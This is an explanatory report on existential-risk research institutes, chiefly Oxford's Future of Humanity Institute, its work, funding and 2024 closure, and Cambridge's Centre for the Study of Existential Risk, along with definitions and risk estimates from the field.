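# Existential-risk research institutes in Britain and America, and the case for founding them in more countries

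## What existential-risk institutes study and how many there are

Existential-risk institutes are research bodies that study events that could end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. Their usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many belong to universities, mostly in the United States and Britain. Their academic field, existential risk studies, is small and young. Sundaram and Mani (2025) wrote *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council. They searched the Scopus database of scholarly literature and found 455 documents up to 2024 that used the term "existential risk". That total may include papers about threats to a single industry rather than to humanity.

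### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. A fatal crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster that humanity survives can therefore be existential if the loss of potential is large and permanent. Bostrom excluded a Nazi-style world regime that lasted a decade, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover from it, but a permanent one would qualify.

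In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, likewise defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Sundaram and Mani use a narrower definition, limited to extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that assessed these dangers for the US government under a 2022 law, uses the term for human extinction alone. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions but not under RAND's.

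Greaves (2023) explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that neither a narrow nor a broad definition is easy to defend. Humanity will die out eventually, so a definition based on extinction has to specify premature extinction. It also has to allow for the possibility that humans evolve into another intelligent species, which need not be a disaster. And it misses cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild. Defining the catastrophe as a loss of most of the future's value covers those cases, but then nobody living under a world dictatorship could be sure that one had occurred, because the dictatorship might yet fall. Greaves preferred a definition based on expected value (the value of each possible future weighted by its probability), but admitted that the argument for it was not conclusive. Philosophers also disagree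 about the ethics. Some doubt that failing to bring future people into existence is a great loss, and on their view premature extinction may not be the worst thing that could happen.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of this larger class. Here the disagreement is over numbers:

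- Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss.
- A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, put the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which today means about 800 million people.
- Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter of the population in 2022, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

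The influenza pandemic of 1918 shows how far apart these figures are. The highest estimate of its toll, 100 million deaths, is ten times the first threshold but only about half the second, because it was 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. Kemp and colleagues set a still higher threshold to separate unprecedented disasters from ones humanity has already lived through, such as the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani call the 10 per cent figure arbitrary, but they and much of the field use it as shorthand for the scale people have in mind.

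Loose definitions cause trouble when researchers compare hazards. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. Ord stressed that these personal judgements were uncertain. Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy put the chance of an eruption big enough to threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani contrast this with Ord's supervolcano figure and conclude that such guesses can lead funders to neglect volcanoes. But Ord was estimating the chance that volcanoes permanently destroy humanity's potential, and a great many eruptions could threaten civilisation without doing that. The gap between the figures therefore does not prove that volcanoes deserve more money, though they may well.

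### From warnings to a field

SJ Beard and Emile Torres trace the field's history in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). Poets and novelists were the first to imagine human extinction from natural causes, as Mary Shelley did in *The Last Man* (1826), whose hero outlives everyone else. Scientists began raising the alarm in earnest after the Second World War. In 1945 veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which two years later introduced the Doomsday Clock to show how close the world was to destruction. The Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs followed in 1957, after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the early 1980s Carl Sagan and other scientists warned of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would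 fail. People like these generally addressed one danger at a time, often one their own science had helped to create, and they wrote to persuade politicians and the public. Their models tended to follow a single chain of causes, such as from war to firestorm to soot to famine.

Philosophers then combined these separate warnings into one subject. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued for studying nuclear war, pandemics and AI together because any of them might cut off everything humanity could later become. The possible loss was enormous, since Sagan had calculated that some 500 trillion people might still be born if humans lasted another 10 million years on Earth. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. From about 2009 effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, brought in money and recruits. Many of the recruits were longtermists,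 who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Beard and Torres identify two waves in the field, the first drawing on transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits, and the second on longtermism. They argue that both waves rested on moral premises most outsiders did not share, which made it harder for the field to work with outsiders.

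More recent work examines how the systems that keep people alive can fail together. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge divided a global catastrophe into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. An asteroid strike fits the scheme if nobody can deflect the asteroid, its dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the darkness ruins food production. A nuclear war could ruin food production in much the same way. This approach has attracted earth scientists, disaster researchers and policy specialists, many of whom are not invested in arguments about trillions of future people. But Beard and Torres, whose history of the field runs to 2020, thought that longtermist effective altruists were still a large part of it and perhaps a significant majority.

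### General, single-hazard and independent bodies

The links between systems are also the main reason to have a general institute, one that studies several existential risks together. S. M. Amadae, who directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this argument in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Eruptions, climate change and nuclear winter can all lead to food shortages, Amadae points out, so one measure to build resilience may help against several dangers. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, says that worries about AI are generally about AI combined with something else, such as nuclear command systems or cyberattacks.

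But general institutes are rare. Physics Today counts Cambridge and Chicago among "a handful of centers" that address several existential risks, and finds that centres more commonly address only one. A single-risk centre studies a hazard such as pandemics or AI, and its staff may think of themselves as public-health or computer-science researchers who happen to work on the worst cases. Independent institutes, which have no host university, can be broad, like the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, or narrow, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on AI.

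### Counting them

In slides from about 2014 titled *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, Krakovna named only four active organisations with that focus: the university institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and the two independent institutes just mentioned. Krakovna listed older bodies such as the Union of Concerned Scientists separately as "less focused".

The much longer appendix to Sundaram and Mani's review lists 4 university institutes mainly devoted to existential and global catastrophic risks, 14 university bodies where existential risk is one focus of study, and 15 independent institutes and think tanks. Another 18 entries are networks and bodies with a specific topic. The growth since 2014 is partly real and partly due to which bodies are counted. The 15 independents include the World Economic Forum and Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, neither of which exists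 to study human extinction. The appendix gives no rule for inclusion. Sundaram and Mani both work at the Cambridge centre, so they are describing a field they belong to.

Of the 18 university bodies, 11 are American and 2 are British. The other five are in Kyoto, Peking, Stockholm, Copenhagen and Hamburg. According to the review's main text, Asia has no institution explicitly focused on these risks, which seems inconsistent with listing Kyoto and Peking. Chicago's laboratory is missing from the review's list, although it had been running a summer research programme since 2022. The table adds it to the 13 British and American entries. A dash means that Sundaram and Mani do not give a founding year.

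| Body | Host | Founded | Hazards or field covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | Several existential risks | Active |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | Several existential risks | Closed |
| Existential Risk Laboratory | Chicago | By 2022 | Several existential risks | Active |
| Center for International Security and Cooperation, with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Stanford | — | AI, climate, biological and nuclear threats | Active |
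| Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | About 1991 | Climate and other global change | Absorbed by a successor |
| Global Systemic Risk programme | Princeton | 2013 | Failures that spread through linked systems | Uncertain |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | 2016 | AI | On the May 2025 list |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown | — | New technology and security | On the May 2025 list |
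| Center for Health Security | Johns Hopkins | — | Pandemics and other biological threats | On the May 2025 list |
| Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs | Harvard | — | Science and international security | On the May 2025 list |
| Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences | University of California, Los Angeles | — | Risk analysis | On the May 2025 list |
| School for the Future of Innovation in Society | Arizona State | — | Innovation and its effects | On the May 2025 list |
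| Center for Population-Level Bioethics | Rutgers | — | Ethics of population health | On the May 2025 list |
| Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies | Hawaii at Manoa | — | Study of possible futures | On the May 2025 list |

Sundaram and Mani date the Cambridge centre to 2011, but Krakovna and Physics Today both give 2012. Stanford's initiative held a one-day symposium in April 2026. The programme, CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026), covers AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats.

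Being on the list is weak evidence that a body still exists. The appendix includes Oxford's institute, which the same review calls "now-shuttered". It also includes the Joint Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News' *Projecting food, water, energy, climate and other global changes* celebrated the programme's 25 years of work in 2017, but MIT has since merged it into a new Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy. The research continues there, with sustainability as its stated subject.

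It is less clear whether Princeton's Global Systemic Risk group still exists. Princeton University's *A Risky Proposition* (2014) described it as a three-year research effort by about two dozen faculty members, along with students and outside researchers. According to Princeton University, the institute that funded the group now runs seminars on "Global Existential Challenges", and the speakers include the group's founder, the sociologist Miguel Centeno. But a seminar series is much less than a research group, and the group may have ended when its funding ran out.

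Removing Oxford and adding Chicago gives 13 university bodies in the two countries, or 12 if Princeton's group no longer exists. This matches the usual "about a dozen", but the count depends on how strictly one reads the phrase "a focus of study". A looser reading might add Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and Berkeley's Risk and Security Lab, one of whose researchers spoke on weapons of mass destruction at the Stanford symposium. Many other university programmes on nuclear weapons or climate change would then belong on the list too.

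The count shrinks just as much if it includes only institutes devoted mainly to existential risk. Harvard's Belfer Center and the risk analysts in Los Angeles may deal with more than one hazard, but existential risk is only one of their interests. Of the bodies that Sundaram and Mani class as mainly devoted to the subject, Cambridge's is the only British or American one still open. Adding Chicago's laboratory brings the count to two, or three if Stanford's initiative, a programme inside a larger security centre, qualifies as an institute.

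## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and why it closed

The Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 as a three-year project and lasted 19 years. Nick Bostrom founded and directed it, and its staff developed many of the ideas that other existential-risk institutes now use. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the most detailed history of the institute. Anders Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, warns readers that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

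### From three researchers to about forty staff

The institute owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. It was then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's group. The journalist Tom Ough tells this story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), a magazine history that draws on interviews with former staff. The other institutes in Martin's new school at Oxford worked on specific problems, while Bostrom's was meant to look for long-term problems that cut across all of them.

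In its early years the institute employed only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to study what they could get grants for. Their first big project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. They produced 40 journal papers and 5 books in under two years, although Sandberg concedes that some of this work served the grants more than the institute's purpose. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a book of the same name. Both brought together people who had been studying separate hazards.

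AI became one of the institute's main subjects partly by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines that far surpass human abilities. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 it added a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Several of them briefed the British parliament, and in 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Toby Ord in a speech to the United Nations.

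### Who paid

From 2005 to 2016 the Martin School supplied £2.5 million, or 60 per cent of the institute's income. The insurer Amlin supplied £0.9 million and private donors about £0.8 million, or 20 per cent each. These figures leave out some research grants, such as the European money for the enhancement project and $1.8 million that the institute's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies.

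Amlin funded the Future of Humanity Institute to study a risk in the insurance industry. Insurers relied on the same few computer models of catastrophes, so one bad model might ruin many of them at once. The researchers devised a way to score this risk, then passed the work to another Oxford institute. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit for the Future of Humanity Institute.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The later grant, which came with few conditions, was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received and about three times what the school, Amlin and private donors had given in total up to 2016. In its last years the institute had enough money but too few staff. A large part of the grant remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity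 to process new hires and its later hiring freezes.

### Starting fields and leaving them to others

Bostrom's researchers looked for an important question that academics had neglected, did enough work to show that progress was possible, and attracted other people to it. They moved on once the field could continue without them. Sandberg compares this to raising seedlings in a greenhouse. The institute also had to be willing to drop topics. It wound down its work on human enhancement from about 2010, when the subject was still popular, because other problems looked more important.

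AI governance is the clearest case of the institute developing a subject and then handing it on. The programme that began in 2017 grew into the institute's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Handing the subject on was only part of the reason, since the team also wanted to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions. The institute also helped start work on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer. A 2007 workshop led to a technical roadmap the next year, but the field is still small.

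It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the institute. Few academic groups worked on existential risk, AI safety and several other subjects in 2005 and many do now, but the institute was rarely the only one. Sandberg acknowledges that outside associates often did most of the work of building a field, while the institute gave them a stable place to meet.

### How likely nature is to wipe out humanity

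One of the institute's best-known results is an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives this limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. That record reflects all natural hazards, known and unknown, whereas adding up the risks from a list of hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of.

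The mathematics is short. If the chance of extinction each year is a constant, μ, then the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had roughly one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 it would have had one chance in ten, which is unlikely but not absurd. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used these two levels, one in a million and one in ten, to set a very safe upper limit on the risk and a less safe one. The limits fall if humanity's record starts earlier:

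| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk is almost certainly below | Yearly risk is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,500 | 1 in 255,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

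The last row is the weakest evidence about the risk to any one species, because the genus lasted for 2 million years but several of its species did not.

Only a species that survived could do this calculation, so humanity's long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Suppose that human species usually died out within 1,000 years and usually needed a million years to develop science. Almost all would die out first, and the few that developed science would typically have done so in only about 1,000 years. Humanity's history is much longer than that, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate even after allowing for luck. In the simplest model, where science arises by chance at a constant rate, allowing for luck loosens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

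The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years. Every species able to ask the question would then have a record at least that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because chance affects most biological and cultural change. They point to artwork and advanced tools in Africa from 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour was widespread in Europe. That seems reasonable, though early art is only indirect evidence that early science was possible.

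They also checked the limits against other records. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years, far less often than even the lowest limit would allow. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, but humans survived the largest of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. Mammal species die out at a rate of up to about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species (1.8 per million species-years). That fits the limits based on *Homo sapiens* but is higher than the 1 in 870,000 in the table's last row, which is another reason not to rely on the limit in that row.

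A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 over a century. Ord's personal estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks this century is more than a hundred times higher, although it also covers disasters that people survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they have much weaker evidence for this. Their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and humanity has not lived with nuclear weapons for long. They cite John F. Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their highest limit. But this calculation multiplies Kennedy's guess by an assumed number, and the year was unusually dangerous. A low natural risk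 is a reason to work on human-made dangers first only if those dangers are large, which the fossil record cannot establish.

Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded the work, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2019).

### When an estimate is less reliable than the risk is small

Human-made risks need a different kind of estimate, and here the institute's researchers showed why very small numbers deserve suspicion. Physicists who planned new particle accelerators had to answer fears that collisions might create a black hole, or a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Their safety studies produced tiny probabilities or dismissed the risk altogether. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected that a study can give only the probability of disaster if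 its own reasoning is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, which is P(X | A). Suppose also that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the report is flawed. The second half of the formula then adds one in a million, making the total risk about a thousand times what the report found. The same correction would hardly matter for an ordinary risk of 10 per cent.

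A flaw rate of one in a thousand may even be generous. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best. Physics may do better, but physicists make mistakes too. Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation:

- Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory, and calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew of the heat from radioactive decay.
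- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an incomplete model. They left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk at less than 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, more than a million times the risk it was meant to rule out. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in the argument. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth and Moon had survived natural collisions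 for billions of years, but observers on a lucky planet would see the same thing even if most planets were destroyed.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and if only one in 10,000 safety arguments this good is flawed, then the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed has to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

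But that figure is also the weak point of their case. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if a safety argument is wrong, and a mistake in a proof of safety does not make an experiment dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the safety argument for the New York collider, for example, their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion a year. The formula is useful for exposing overconfidence, but much less so for producing a better estimate.

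Ord and colleagues also answered several objections. One is that an unknown error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report found. That is possible, but an estimate already close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. Another is that their own paper might be wrong. They reply that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, the report's estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in 10 million. They advise finding independent arguments, so that if one fails another still holds. A later study of black holes at Geneva did this by arguing that they would evaporate, that if they did not evaporate they probably could not lose their electric charge, and that if such black holes were dangerous they would already have destroyed dense stars.

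*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the law. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole study, had spoken at the institute of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the reasoning behind such a number is unlikely to be reliable enough to make it reassuring. The warning also applies to the institute's own upper limits on extinction risk. The claim that the risk is "almost certainly below 1 in 14,000" rests on a one-in-a-million likelihood, and the chance that the model is wrong must be much larger than that.

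### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money and hiring. The faculty later allowed some exceptions, but researchers left and Bostrom could replace few of them. By mid-2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

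Sandberg attributes the decline to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The staff jokingly measured administrative effort in "Oxfords". One Oxford was 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. The bureaucracy sometimes prevented research. Jan Kulveit, who led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, told Ough that a donor had offered money to extend it to the whole world. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

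The university has said much less about why the institute closed. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times in 2024 that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". The spokesperson praised the institute's contribution but gave no other reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted this.

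Ough spreads the blame more widely than Sandberg does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". University staff complained that researchers used the wrong email service and travelled without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the bill. More seriously, the faculty wanted papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Attempts to fix the relationship made it worse. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's training programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that criticised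 Bostrom for delegating poorly and neglecting the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

Other coverage gave more weight to reputation. The student newspaper Cherwell headlined its story *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, though it too reported the complaints about bureaucracy. In January 2023 Bostrom had published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He had learned that Emile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, was about to make it public. Critics took the email, and an apology that many found inadequate, as evidence that longtermism had roots in eugenics. The university suspended Bostrom for several months, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought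 the apology sincere. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised large sums to longtermist causes, had also embarrassed the effective altruist movement when he went bankrupt amid fraud in late 2022.

Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, which began in 2020, before either scandal broke, but both may have made the institute harder to defend in 2023. Bostrom says the university denied any link between the email and the closure. Dislike of effective altruism does not fully explain the closure either, since the Global Priorities Institute had similar ties to the movement, belonged to the same faculty and stayed open for another 15 months. The most plausible explanation is that the institute had outgrown its host and managed the relationship badly, and that the faculty had little reason to put up with the trouble. But this explanation rests largely on what former staff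 say. Chris Timpson, the faculty's chair from 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with its standard statement.

The faculty's reasons for the original freeze are still not public. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a 2024 report from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, listed personnel, administration, funding priorities and dissatisfaction with the research as possible reasons, but did not establish which applied. It is also unclear why no rescue succeeded. The staff discussed hiring a chief executive to run the institute under Bostrom, moving to an Oxford college or to the physics faculty, and leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, which they valued, although their own AI governance team had done so in 2021 and done well.

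### Sandberg's lessons

Sandberg thinks the institute succeeded because it worked on subjects before they were fashionable and stayed with them. Stable money with few restrictions is more useful for this than a very large grant. Bostrom also protected researchers from teaching and most administration, held few planning meetings, and hired people with unusual backgrounds on contracts of two or three years. He offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of them. Short contracts let him take chances on people, but they made the institute easy to close, because the faculty could let the contracts run out.

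The institute's failures were mostly in management. The staff did not put enough effort into university politics, and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take a message. They also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as the institute grew. These failures were partly a result of Bostrom keeping researchers away from the university, which gave them time to think but left the institute with few allies when it needed them.

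Sandberg doubts that anyone could build another such institute. He quotes a colleague who says that it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, not on any structure. An administrator who copied its organisation chart would be like a "cargo cult", imitating the form without what made it work. But members of any admired group might say this, and the same colleague thought that the institute's ideas and culture had already spread well beyond Oxford. Sandberg advises founders to first ask which important topics their organisation should work on. He was fairly relaxed about the institute's closure, since organisations that outlive their purpose use up resources that something new could use better.

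### The Global Priorities Institute and where the staff went

Oxford's other institute in this area lasted only seven years. The Global Priorities Institute opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. Its researchers used philosophy, economics and later psychology to study how people who want to do the most good should choose between causes. Hilary Greaves was its first director. The economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed her, according to Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

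The Global Priorities Institute was more conventional than Bostrom's institute and published widely in mainstream journals. Existential risk was one of its many subjects, and its researchers did not all favour spending more on it. Its publications include both Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The institute also held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists, who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and Zurich.

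The Future of Humanity Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its own history gives no reason, and neither lack of money nor trouble with the faculty is an established cause. Open Philanthropy had given £2,065,000 towards its running costs, and two later grants from the same funder came to £2,395,000. Those grants show that the institute had a willing funder fairly late in its life, but not whether the funding would have continued.

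Bostrom has continued to write, and his former colleagues have moved to other organisations. Ough reported in 2024 that Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI. Other former staff work at AI companies, think-tanks and government agencies. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop a standard way of training language models from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

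The two institutes had moved in 2021 into Trajan House, an Oxford office building that the university shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*, written at the time, they needed room to expand. *Trajan House current goals and updates* now lists the main tenants as Forethought, an independent research group, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and advertises space for three to five more organisations.

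## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is the main general institute left at a British university now that Oxford's has closed. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, but it had no research team until 2015. It studies catastrophes, advises governments and now teaches a master's degree.

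### A famous university for an unfamiliar subject

In 2011 Price and Tallinn shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was spending much of his time trying to persuade people that AI could endanger humanity (Hebden, *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, 2015). According to the University of Cambridge, he told Price that when he felt pessimistic, he rated an accident involving AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was surprised to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had written about catastrophic risks in *Our Final Century* (2003), and the three agreed to set up a centre. AI had brought Price and Tallinn together, but under Rees's influence they also took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering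 (deliberately altering the climate).

Price openly wanted to use Cambridge's reputation. He accepted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, and he thought this was a danger in itself, since serious researchers might ignore a real risk that sounded far-fetched. Cambridge could give the subject "academic respectability". The founders also filled their advisory board with eminent people such as Stephen Hawking, which Price told Hebden was "to counter any perception of flakiness".

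By 2015 Price believed the plan was working. AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, which he attributed partly to CSER. It is hard to tell how much CSER contributed, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also become a bestseller and the founders of the AI company DeepMind had begun to voice their own concerns.

CSER's founders launched a website in June 2012 and in November brought in Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who at one time also managed Oxford's institute, to build up the organisation. He told Hebden it was a misconception that a university "just gives you money" when famous people set up a centre. In April 2015 CSER was still a network of people without premises. Grants and individual donations then paid for a small research team, and the first postdoctoral researchers started that September, according to CSER's *About us*.

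In September 2014 CSER organised a meeting on existential risk with the German government, and in March 2015 it opened a seminar series with a debate about bird flu. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had added mutations to the H5N1 virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that each year of this work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths, because an accidental release, though unlikely, could start a pandemic that could kill more than a billion people. He thought the research would be too dangerous even if the true figure were a thousand times lower. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had worked on the original H5N1 study, replied that such research was essential for deciding whether to spend millions preparing for a pandemic that could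 easily arise naturally. CSER needed no laboratory or research team to stage this debate, and meetings of experts have remained one of its main methods.

### Directors, staff and funders

Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's other two centres are the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a centre for human-inspired AI. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became CSER's director in July 2023 (CSER, 2023). By November 2024 Columbia had recruited him back as a vice dean for AI, and CSER was looking for a successor.

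The new post was initially for one year. CSER's job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, made a permanent position conditional on the success of the new master's degree. The director's duties included efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", so after 12 years CSER's managers did not regard its future at Cambridge as settled.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, took over as director in March 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae* describes her research on nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She was still director in June 2026, longer than the one year advertised, though this does not prove that Cambridge has made the post permanent.

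*About us* lists a full-time team of 14, an undated figure that may be several years old. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, names Jessica Bland as deputy director and Charlotte Hammer as an assistant professor specialising in health security. Most of the others listed are research associates or academic project managers.

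CSER's money comes from several charities and the state. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for its main project on research methods. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding agency, supports a programme that helps public servants find and use research, and the University of Cambridge has advertised a CSER post on it that is funded until July 2029. A 2025 paper about systemic risk, discussed below, acknowledges the Grantham Foundation, the Leverhulme Trust, the Isaac Newton Trust and the investment firm Baillie Gifford. These acknowledgements give no amounts, so they do not show whether CSER depends heavily on any one funder.

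### What the centre studies

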